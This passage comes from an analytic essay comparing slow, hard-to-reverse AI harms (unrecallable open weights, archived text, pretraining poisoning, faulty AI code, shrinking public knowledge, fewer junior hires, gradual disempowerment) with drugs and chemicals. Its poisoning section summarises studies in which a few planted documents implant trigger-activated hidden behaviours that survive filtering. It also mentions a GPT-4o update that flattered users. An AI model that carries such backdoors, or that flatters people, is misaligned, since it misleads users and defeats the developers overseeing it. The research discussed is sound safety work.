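A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model by switching it off, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can take down its download page but can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

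In February 2023, Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but these could not retrieve copies that people had already saved. Only their owners can delete those copies, and the files don't wear out in any way that matters here because perfect new copies are so easy to make. This makes τ in the decay equation effectively infinite.

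But hardly anyone has a reason to use that model today, because people can download much better ones. If use of a published model halves every year, it falls to 12.5% of its original level after three years, even if every copy still exists. All use after the starting date adds up to about 1.4 years' worth at the original rate. For CFC-11, the same calculation gives 52 years' worth.

Defences may also improve. A model that could find security holes in 2023 software will find fewer once companies have fixed them. This doesn't protect against every kind of misuse, because a fix helps only where somebody installs it, and some knowledge stays dangerous.

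Falling use is reassuring only if harmful use falls too. Suppose a model has a million users, of whom 10,000 misuse it. The number of other users halves every year as they move to better products, while the misusers stay because nobody can monitor them or cut them off. After three years, total use has fallen by 87%, but misuse hasn't fallen.

Many misusers would also move to newer downloadable models, so deleting every copy of the old weights would prevent little harm. But the newer weights are just as hard to recall. The most capable model that anyone can download may therefore improve from year to year, but it can't get worse, even if each model eventually falls out of use. Downloadable models as a group resemble CFCs more closely than any single model does, because new releases keep adding to what is already available.

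### Generated text and poisoned documents

A website owner can delete an AI-generated article, but an archive may already have saved it. The non-profit Common Crawl regularly copies a large part of the public web and keeps the dated copies for anyone to use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. An article deleted today could therefore still be in the training data for a model built next year.

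Developers can filter out generated text if they can recognise it. That is difficult when it reads like human writing, so dates may be more useful than style. The economist Joshua Gans suggests a library of records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people could check whether a document existed before AI could easily forge it. He is worried that someone might falsify the historical record, but the same timestamps would help developers find text from before 2023.

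Stored text has no effect until somebody reads it or trains a model on it. Its effect on later models can depend on how much other text there is, as in the bell-curve example of model collapse. Adding other text can therefore reduce the harm, even if nobody deletes the stored text.

Dilution gives much less protection against poisoning, in which someone plants documents to make a model misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which a small and nearly constant number of documents implanted a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. The implanted behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a particular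 phrase, was harmless. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Souly and colleagues also found that the hidden behaviour slowly weakened when they continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, so clean training can act as a form of clearance. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, and they compared only three mixtures, so the experiment doesn't provide anything like a half-life.

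Graf and colleagues later simulated the steps between a public web page and a training set to test whether planted text would reach a model. Filters discarded the large majority of the affected pages, but the web is so big that the remainder could still matter. Having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed the crudest kinds of poison but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Fine-tuning on clean examples afterwards removed most of the effect in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained, but the smallest model kept more of it. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so this result offers limited reassurance about commercial systems. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the question from what a poisoned model writes to what a poisoned agent does.

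Graf and colleagues point out that a developer who discovers poisoned data after training may have to retrain the model from scratch. Removing the poisoned documents from the training data does not fix models already trained on them, though it protects later ones.

### Code that outlives the tool

A company that stops using an AI coding assistant keeps the code the assistant wrote. That code stays until somebody replaces it, which may take a long time, as it did with programs that stored years as two digits. Code written by people lasts too, so persistence alone does not make AI-written code worse. The AI adds to the harm if its code has more faults than a programmer's would, or if its faults are harder to find and fix.

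Suppose an assistant has left 1,000 faults in a company's software, and engineers find and fix 20% of the remaining faults each year. Five years after the company drops the assistant, about 330 are left. If the engineers stop looking because they think dropping the assistant solved the problem, all 1,000 remain. The repair rate here depends on people, and it could fall if programmers who learn with AI end up worse at debugging, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests they might.

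Nobody could remove CFCs from the stratosphere, even after scientists understood how the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, but engineers can fix a known software fault in thousands of systems within days if they know where it is. A company that records which code came from which model can search that code for mistakes the model tends to make.

The evidence that these things persist is better than the evidence that their harm does.

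| What remains | What removes it | What reduces the harm sooner | Grade for persistence | Grade for lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Every owner deleting their copy | Falling use, better defences | Demonstrated | Argued |
| Generated text | Deletion from websites and archives | Filtering, dilution | Demonstrated | Laboratory-only, for effects on later models |
| Poisoned documents | Deletion from training collections | Clean training, or retraining from scratch | Laboratory-only | Laboratory-only, for harmless behaviours in fairly small models |
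| AI-written code | Rewriting it | Finding and fixing faults | Demonstrated for code in general | Argued |

### Learning from a release that nobody can undo

Some economists argue that AI should spread slowly while society finds out what harm it does. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about the risks over time, and the best path of adoption in their model is gradual. Gans (2024) objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that this assumes people can learn about the harms without using the technology. If they can learn only by using it, they learn nothing during a delay, and faster adoption reveals the problems sooner.

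Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period if everybody adopts it, and with probability μ it also does damage d, which is greater than b. A planner chooses how much AI to allow in the first period. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of people who have adopted it, so full adoption always reveals whether it is harmful. The planner values the second period at a fraction δ of the first.

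If the planner can withdraw the AI after discovering harm, full adoption is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

If withdrawal is impossible, it is worth

(1 + δ)(b − μd)

The first is larger by δμ(d − b), which is the value of being able to recall the AI. The table gives the best level of first-period adoption when b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9. Two formulas in Gans's 2024 draft contain algebra slips, so these figures come directly from the payoffs in his model.

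| Chance that the AI is harmful | If withdrawal is possible | If withdrawal is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 100% | None |
| 50% | None | None |

When withdrawal is possible, the case for learning by use is strong. At 40%, the planner should let everybody adopt the AI despite expecting a loss in the first period, because the information is worth more than the loss. When withdrawal is impossible, the chance to learn can either reduce adoption or increase it. At 30%, a planner who would have allowed full adoption if there were nothing to learn now holds back. At 35%, a planner who would otherwise have refused allows some adoption in order to learn. Irreversibility therefore weakens Gans's argument for speed but does not always reverse it.

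The argument also depends on the harm appearing in time, and delayed harms may not. Suppose that even with full adoption, the harm from a harmful AI becomes visible in the first period only with probability q. The value of recall then falls to δμq(d − b), at least for a planner who would keep using the AI if no harm appeared. If q is close to zero, being able to withdraw the AI is worth almost nothing, because nobody will see a reason to withdraw it. At a 40% chance of harm, full adoption in the reversible case is worthwhile only if q is above about 53%. Gans assumes that the absence of visible harm is evidence of safety, but for asbestos and mesothelioma, q would have been zero in any first period shorter than ten years.

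Publishing a model's weights is about as hard to reverse as anything in AI, but it has benefits that a hosted model can't fully match. Researchers can examine and change the model's internals, as Kirk and colleagues did for their trial, and most of the work on what causes subliminal learning also used open models. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company. Supporters also argue that open release keeps a few large firms from controlling the technology.

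Downloaded models can't be recalled even if they are dangerous, but this also protects people who depend on them. If the people attached to GPT-4o had been running their own copies, nobody could have taken it away from them. A business that builds its work around a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will retire it.

In Gans's model, at a 30% chance of harm, full adoption is worth 0.73 with recall and 0.19 without it. Open release would have to produce about 28% more benefit in each period than the hosted version to make up the difference. The numbers are invented, so this is only a rough guide. A real comparison would also have to consider whether a similar AI model is already available to download. If it is, withholding this one prevents less harm and recall is worth less.

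Deploying a hosted model is only partly reversible. Shutting the model down stops new output at once, but the text it has already produced remains in archives and its code remains in other people's systems, so shutdown is limited as a safety measure. A planner could reasonably call the same product reversible for one harm and irreversible for another.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that new technologies often have consequences that are hard to reverse, and he recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited. A developer could do this by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later, which would give outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still correct or withdraw the model. Six months might be enough to reveal security flaws that attackers find quickly, but not a loss of skill that takes years of use to appear. The developer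 therefore has to base the waiting period on how long the suspected harm takes to appear. A rival may publish a similar model in the meantime.

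## Harm that travels slowly through shared knowledge, labour markets and institutions

Diclofenac is a painkiller that doctors have prescribed since the 1970s. Its patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies began selling cheap versions, and from about 1994 farmers gave it to their cattle. The drug did not harm the cattle. But farmers relied on vultures to dispose of dead cattle, and a vulture that fed on a recently treated animal could die of kidney failure within days. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, and over 95% of them disappeared within a few years.

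Nobody knew the cause until Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues (2004) traced the deaths in neighbouring Pakistan to the livestock drug diclofenac, as they reported in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*. They examined 259 dead vultures and found that 85% had uric acid deposits on their organs, usually a sign of kidney failure. Tests on the freshest bodies ruled out heavy metals, pesticides and several viruses. Because vultures eat dead livestock, the researchers then asked 74 vets and drug sellers which livestock drugs can damage kidneys and also work when swallowed. Diclofenac was the only one. They found it in all 25 of the vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 without kidney failure.

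Oaks and colleagues next fed 20 captive vultures meat containing diclofenac. Thirteen died, including all ten that received the largest doses, while six vultures fed clean meat survived. The survivors they later dissected had no detectable diclofenac left. A single meal either killed a bird quickly or did no lasting harm that they could find. The drug therefore doesn't seem to build up in vultures the way doxorubicin's damage builds up in a patient's heart.

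Rhys Green and colleagues calculated in 2004 that a lethal dose in fewer than one carcass in 100 could explain the collapse of the vulture population, because the birds breed slowly and each one eats from many carcasses a year.

### From dead vultures to human deaths

Vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, whereas dogs and rats leave flesh behind and spread diseases such as rabies. In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, Frank and Sudarshan (2024) tested whether more people died after the vultures were gone.

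Nobody had counted vultures district by district before the collapse, so Frank and Sudarshan used maps of where the affected species can live. Across 153 districts with complete records from 1988 to 2005, they compared death rates in districts that suited vultures well with rates in districts that suited them poorly. The rates followed similar trends until 1993 and then diverged. From 2000 to 2005, the districts that suited vultures well had about 0.48 extra deaths a year per 1,000 people, an increase of 4.7%. Frank and Sudarshan put the total at about 104,000 additional deaths a year.

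The increase was larger in towns, where carcass dumps are close to many people. It was also larger in districts with a lot of livestock, as we would expect if rotting carcasses were responsible. But the size of the effect depends on the method. The estimate for 2000 to 2005 is 0.48 deaths per 1,000 with an adjustment for each state's own trend, and 1.26 without it. In a larger sample of up to 324 districts, the adjusted estimate is 0.26 or less, which could be chance, though the estimate for towns is still about 0.6. The link to human deaths is therefore less certain than the link to vulture deaths, which rests on a feeding experiment.

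Vets studying cattle would have found nothing wrong however long they looked, and neither would doctors studying people who took diclofenac, because the people who died had usually not taken the drug. Much of the delay also came from the time it took to discover the harm. Human death rates had settled at their higher level by about 2000, but Oaks and colleagues published the cause of the vultures' deaths in 2004, India banned the drug for animals in 2006, and Frank and Sudarshan published their estimate of the human deaths in 2024.

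### When every use is justified

A farmer who gave diclofenac to a lame cow was trying to help it, but antibiotics are a clearer example of harm that comes from many reasonable decisions. Each course of treatment kills susceptible bacteria and leaves more room for any that resist the drug. The patient recovers, and the resistant bacteria may spread to other people. Murray and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet* that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

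A simple calculation shows why this takes a while to notice. Let R be the number of resistant infections for every susceptible one, and suppose that total antibiotic use multiplies R by w each year. After t years,

R(t) = R(0)wᵗ

If R starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every year, about 1.3% of infections are resistant after seven years, 9% after ten and 45% after thirteen. In a trial run in the first year, the drug would work for almost everyone.

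To detect this harm, researchers have to compare places or periods with different total antibiotic use. Comparing people who take antibiotics with people who don't would miss it, because the people who need them are usually better off for taking them. Frank and Sudarshan similarly compared districts instead of cattle owners. A study of AI could correctly find that every user benefits and still miss that something they all share is getting worse.

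### Questions that nobody posts

Programmers have long helped each other on public websites. On Stack Overflow, the best known, one person posts a question, others answer for free, and anyone with the same problem can read the exchange years later. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets an answer sooner but leaves no public record for others to find.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) measured the first part of this change by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Some were in Russian and Chinese, for users with limited access to ChatGPT, and others were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then worse at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The researchers treat the 25% as a lower bound, since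 some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too.

Experienced users cut back on posting about as much as new ones, and the votes that posts received did not change significantly. This suggests that the missing posts were not mostly beginners' questions that the site had already answered many times, whose loss would matter less.

The site has continued to shrink, and by the end of 2025 people were posting only a few thousand new questions a month, down from around 200,000 at its busiest. AI probably did not cause all of that fall, because questions were already declining before ChatGPT and many users had complained about strict moderators. The 25% estimate is better evidence of AI's effect than the total fall, because the comparison sites help to separate that effect from other causes.

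Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but no evidence of one in Reddit's communities for programmers. They suggest that people go to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot replaces less well. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and it blamed AI summaries and social media. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer volunteers, but the fall in page views doesn't show that volunteering has declined.

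The decline in posting harms people only if they lose answers they would otherwise have had. Suppose 1,000 programmers run into the same obscure fault in new software, and each would need an hour to solve it alone. If the first one posts the solution and the rest find it in five minutes each, they spend about 84 hours in total. If each instead solves it with a chatbot in ten minutes, they spend about 167 hours. Each saves 50 minutes compared with working alone and is pleased with the chatbot, but together they spend about twice as long as they would have with a posted solution.

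The numbers are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the result. A chatbot that solved the fault in two minutes would do better than the public answer, and it might do so by reading the software's documentation and testing possible solutions, without any help from Stack Overflow. The company that runs it could also train on the 1,000 conversations, if its terms allow, so that the next version can give the answer. The knowledge would then still exist, but only the company's customers could use it, and nobody outside the company could correct it. Research on model collapse gives reason to doubt that generated text could replace the missing posts.

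Researchers could look for the harm by comparing software released before the decline in public posting with similar software released after it. If public knowledge has shrunk enough to matter, both people and AI models should be worse at solving unusual problems with the newer software, even when its documentation is equally good. No such comparison has established this yet. Studies have demonstrated the decline, and there is good evidence that AI caused part of it, but researchers have only argued, not shown, that people are worse off as a result.

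### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

A firm that uses AI for simple work may stop hiring the beginners who used to do it. This saves money, and the firm can still hire experienced people whom other firms have trained. If most firms do the same, there will eventually be fewer experienced people to hire. This differs from workers losing skills or failing to learn them while using AI, because the beginners never get the job.

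The most detailed evidence on the first step comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2026 edition), which uses records up to June 2026 for millions of US workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. They find no evidence of widespread job losses. However, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs with many tasks that AI can do is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Their summary of the new edition, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that the gap has widened since they first described it in August 2025.

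The 19% is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11%.

Critics have offered other explanations. Economists at Google pointed to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which can lead fast-growing firms to stop hiring, and many of those firms employ programmers. In their November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole firm and still found a 16% relative decline. The decline also remained when they excluded technology firms. These results are good evidence against the simplest form of the interest-rate explanation. However, a firm short of money may cut junior hiring first, and firm-wide controls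 would not fully remove that effect.

Remote work is another possible cause. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, and Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) found that software engineers received more feedback on their code when they sat close to their teammates. A firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Since people can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, the resulting decline in hiring beginners would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their result also holds when they exclude jobs suited to remote work. But excluding those jobs probably removes a large part of the group that AI is supposed to affect, so it can't fully settle the question.

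They also found that the declines were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself, rather than jobs where it mainly helps a person do it. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

Other studies partly support this. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes similar negative effects on the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so any decline that began earlier that year needs another cause. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) found that US firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring fewer people. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours, though their data covered only about the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

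The next step, from fewer juniors to fewer seniors, is mostly arithmetic. A profession that hires 1,000 people a year, who become senior after 10 years and retire after 40, would normally have 30,000 seniors. The table shows what happens if hiring falls by 20%, either permanently or for ten years.

| Years after hiring falls | Seniors, if the fall is permanent | Seniors, if hiring recovers after 10 years |
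|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 30 | 26,000 | 28,000 |
| 40 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| 50 | 24,000 | 30,000 |

For the first ten years, the number of seniors doesn't change, so by the time employers notice a shortage, they are ten years too late to stop it from starting. Even if hiring returns to normal after a decade, the profession still has 2,000 too few seniors between years 20 and 40, because normal hiring doesn't replace the people who weren't hired, who would have been in mid-career by then.

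The model excludes other ways to fill senior jobs. Employers who run short of senior staff can raise pay, bring back retirees, promote people sooner or retrain workers from other fields. A hospital can't promote a first-year doctor to surgeon, but many professions have more flexible career paths.

AI could also reduce the number of seniors needed. If the profession needs only 20,000 in 40 years, then 24,000 is too many, and the firms that stopped hiring juniors were right. The harm depends on AI becoming able to replace beginners and then remaining unable to replace experts for several decades. AI has improved quickly, so this may not be the most likely outcome, but it would be serious in fields where an expert has to check what AI produces.

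The employment gap for young workers has been demonstrated. AI's role in causing it is plausible but disputed, and the later shortage of senior workers has been argued for but not demonstrated. The table below compares the evidence for these claims with the evidence on diclofenac.

| Link | Diclofenac in India | Public answers | Junior hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something people share shrinks | Measured: vultures down by over 95% | Measured: a few thousand new questions a month on Stack Overflow | Measured for new entrants: 19% below less exposed peers |
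| The product causes the decline | Shown by experiment, in Pakistan | Estimated from comparison sites: 25% in six months | Disputed |
| People lose something they relied on | Supported indirectly: larger effects where there is more livestock | Inferred | Inferred: fewer seniors from 10 years on |
| People are worse off | Estimated: death rates 4.7% higher | Inferred | Inferred |

Someone drawing up the first column in 1998 could have filled in only the top row with any confidence, but most declines in a shared resource do not end in 100,000 deaths a year. The blanks in the other two columns are therefore not evidence for or against future harm.

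### Why institutions serve people

Vultures cleaned up carcasses because they were hungry, and better public health was a by-product. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that much of what institutions do for people is also a by-product.

Kulveit and colleagues start from two ways people keep the economy, the state and culture working in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these systems can't function without people. Companies need workers to make things and customers to buy them. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials willing to carry out orders. Even a dictator has reasons to educate the population and avoid provoking the army. Kulveit and colleagues consider this second influence more important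 and easier to overlook, because we have never seen a society without it.

AI could remove it by doing the work instead. This could happen even if every AI system does what it is told, as when a company replaces its staff with AI or a government uses AI to run its police force. Each has a reason to go ahead, because a rival that does so first may produce more cheaply or defend itself better, and may then take business or power from those that hold back. Firms may also stop training people for work that they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch more necessary when it comes.

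Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer depends on them for revenue. If it later cuts the payments or cancels an election, they can't threaten to stop working.

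In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state behaves. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The researchers think the process could become irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

Their best evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to be less answerable to them, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil. That suggests that laws, habits and elections can keep a government answerable to its people even when it doesn't need their money. It is much harder to say how long they could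 do so if the government didn't need people's labour or obedience either, and no country has tried it.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the share of income that goes to labour should eventually fall. In the data they cite, it has stayed close to 60% in the US for more than a century, through electrification and computerisation. They expect AI to be different because it could replace human thinking in general, whereas a calculator replaced only arithmetic. They suggest watching AI's own share of GDP, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch still comes from people. They admit that it is hard to measure how well a whole society serves human interests, because there is nothing outside it to compare it with. Anyone who tried to include institutions in a formal safety specification would face the same difficulty.

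### Gradual loss or sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative hypothesis", in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one extremely powerful system suddenly takes over.

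She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust, criminals have broken into millions of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilisation survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe any official source begin to riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

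Such a danger could stay hidden for years. Suppose a society can survive a shock of up to 100 units, but loses 3 units of this capacity every year. The worst shock in most years is 40 units. For 20 years the society recovers from every shock, so it looks resilient. In year 21 its capacity is down to 37, and a 40-unit shock, which it has survived many times before, brings it down.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is more like doxorubicin than diclofenac, because the damage builds up until it passes a threshold. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a threshold or a trigger. Power cuts might become rarer and GDP might grow every year, while people's wishes have less and less effect on what happens. Researchers could test the accumulative hypothesis by checking whether power grids, markets and public services take longer to recover from shocks of the same size. Gradual disempowerment calls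 for a different measurement, because recovery times might stay short throughout.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more connected. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about how quickly trouble spreads, but it is weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, because most economies were growing again within about a year.

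Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She answers that the complexity is real, so a model that includes it is more realistic than a simple story about one runaway machine. Even if that is true, the hypothesis is still hard to test, because if almost any combination of problems could lead to collapse, it is unclear which observations would count against it. She calls for simulations and research into early warning signs, which would help.

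### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticises both accounts, mainly for leaving out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička reads every feedback in the two papers as making matters worse, so that society slides towards disaster with little resistance. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded protection from AI. People who lose their jobs to AI will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

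He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. He therefore expects several futures, with reversals and conflicts, rather than one global decline.

Expectations can also affect how AI develops. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who believe that AI is about to take over may elect governments that restrict it, or may give up and let the takeover happen. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become powerful enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the feared technology exists. A widely believed forecast of gradual disempowerment could therefore help prevent that disempowerment.

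Both papers predate this critique but contain partial answers to it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries during the decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop a revolt before it began. They also argue that competition between countries pushes governments to adopt AI even when they would prefer not to. That pressure has limits, though, since European countries have kept expensive worker protections through decades of trade competition.

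Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less well than they seem to. The Luddites lost, and the writers won some of what they wanted because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of bargaining power will disappear. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting, and examples from that period can't show what would happen later. Jedlička doesn't claim that his mechanisms rule out a gradual decline. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that suppressed unrest could leave those in power stronger than before.

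The case for the institutional pathway rests on argument and on evidence for some of its parts from other settings, such as the behaviour of oil states. Researchers have not observed AI making a government or an economy less responsive to people by reducing its need for them. One way to look for this effect is to compare the outcomes of strikes. If AI is weakening workers' bargaining power, the concessions that strikes win in AI-exposed industries should fall relative to those won in industries where AI can do little of the work.

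## Where the comparison with drugs and chemicals fails

### A mineral stays the same, but AI products change

Asbestos put in a wall in 1960 is the same mineral today, so studies of people who breathed it then still apply to anyone who drills into that wall. AI products change much faster than researchers can study their long-term effects. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models held the lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. At that rate, the lead would change about seven times during a year-long study.

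People's exposure probably changes more slowly than this. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. People also keep using models that have lost the lead. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and some subscribers were still using it in ChatGPT in February 2026. But a developer can update a model without renaming it, so two people who used "GPT-4o" may have used different versions.

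Bogen acknowledges the problem in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* She writes that the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, while AI models keep proliferating and minor tweaks can change how safe they are. Kirk's trial supports her point about tweaks, because adjusting one model's internal activity changed how attached people became to it.

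One reply is that the exposure that matters may be to a class of products, as it was with cigarettes. Tobacco companies changed their blends and added filters, and smokers switched brands. Researchers could still link smoking to lung cancer by asking how many cigarettes people smoked and for how long, because every brand's smoke contained the same kinds of carcinogens.

This reply works when all the versions share the cause of the harm. Failure to learn a skill is a likely example, since a student who copies answers from a chatbot misses the practice whichever company made the chatbot. But GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm, so the harmful class is probably AI that does the work for the user, not AI in general.

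The reply fails when the harm depends on the version of the chatbot. Suppose someone divides a year equally among seven chatbots, and only one of them is harmful. A study that counts total hours will find that AI use does a seventh as much damage per hour as the harmful chatbot. That average is correct for the year, but it overstates the harm from six of the chatbots, understates the harm from the other, and is little help in predicting the harm from an eighth.

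Frequent updates can help researchers tell whether a harm comes from one model or from the whole class. If the harm keeps growing at the same rate after a developer replaces one model with another, it probably comes from the class. An abrupt change in the rate makes the individual model a more likely cause.

The chemicals in use also change more than the objection implies. PFAS are a family of thousands of compounds, and manufacturers have replaced some of them with closely related ones that later raised similar concerns. Chemical regulators therefore also have to decide whether to judge each compound separately or the family as a whole.

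### Hours of use are a poor measure of dose

A milligram of doxorubicin is the same substance in every patient, but someone might spend an hour with a chatbot fixing code, translating a lease or talking about a divorce. Total hours of chatbot use combine these different exposures, so they measure dose less well than total milligrams of a single drug.

The same use can also affect people in opposite ways. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with higher momentary well-being for some, lower for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Patients also vary in how well they tolerate doxorubicin, but the drug doesn't improve anyone's heart function. When effects go in both directions, gains for some people can cancel out harm to others in the average. If a chatbot lowers 100 people's well-being by 10 points, raises another 100 people's by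 10 and does nothing to 800 more, the average effect is zero.

Li and colleagues suggest measuring more specific things than time, such as how often an assistant endorses a claim without good reason, whether its recommendations become narrower, and whether it keeps using a weakness it has inferred about the user. Any of these might work as a dose, but researchers still have to check whether they predict harm.

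AI harms also lack a known biological route, and knowing the mechanism would help a lot more here than it did with cigarettes. Doctors accepted that smoking causes lung cancer before they could explain how, and Herbst linked DES to vaginal cancer by comparing family histories, but in both cases the effect was very large. Smokers are well over ten times as likely to get lung cancer as people who have never smoked, whereas the association between earlier chatbot use and later well-being in Zhang's study was tiny. A small difference between the kinds of people who use chatbots heavily and lightly could produce an association that size.

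### What a developer can fix within days

A company can withdraw an AI model update that people are already using, unlike a drug that a patient has already swallowed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI could act so quickly because the flattery was obvious. A fast remedy can't help with a delayed harm until somebody discovers it. Indian farmers had used diclofenac for ten years when researchers published that it was killing vultures, and India banned it two years later. Ending its use immediately on publication would have avoided only the last two of those twelve years.

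Once somebody has discovered the harm, the value of a central fix depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What a central fix can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative exposure | Stop new damage to every user at once | Damage that doesn't heal |
| Dependence | Restore the product, or withdraw it gradually | The dependence itself |
| Passage to later generations | Let the developer retrain its next model | Models that others have trained on the output |
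| Persistence | Stop new output | Published weights, archived text and existing code |
| Slow environmental pathway | Reduce further losses | Losses so far, such as juniors whom nobody hired |

A central fix helps most with cumulative exposure, provided that people recover. In the equation for damage and repair, the fix sets d to zero. With a repair rate of 2%, someone with 50 units of damage would have about 27 left after the time 30 uses would have taken. If nothing heals, all 50 remain. A central fix also helps with harm passed to later models, because a developer that still has the earlier model and its data can train the next one again. Doctors had no equivalent remedy for the daughters of women who took DES.

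When users depend on a product, central control is also part of the danger, because the company can remove the product overnight as well as restore it. A bad update can also reach every user, whereas a bad batch of pills reaches only some patients.

None of this applies to models that people run on their own computers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that downloadable models are only months behind the best hosted ones. So even after a developer fixes its own product, people may still be able to download a similar model with the same fault.

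### People can change the delay

An employer can stop exposing workers to asbestos, but can't do much about how long mesothelioma takes to develop in those who have already breathed it in. With AI, much of the delay depends on how people respond. Teachers who suspect students rely on chatbots can move exams back into the classroom, and a firm that expects a shortage of senior staff can start training juniors again.

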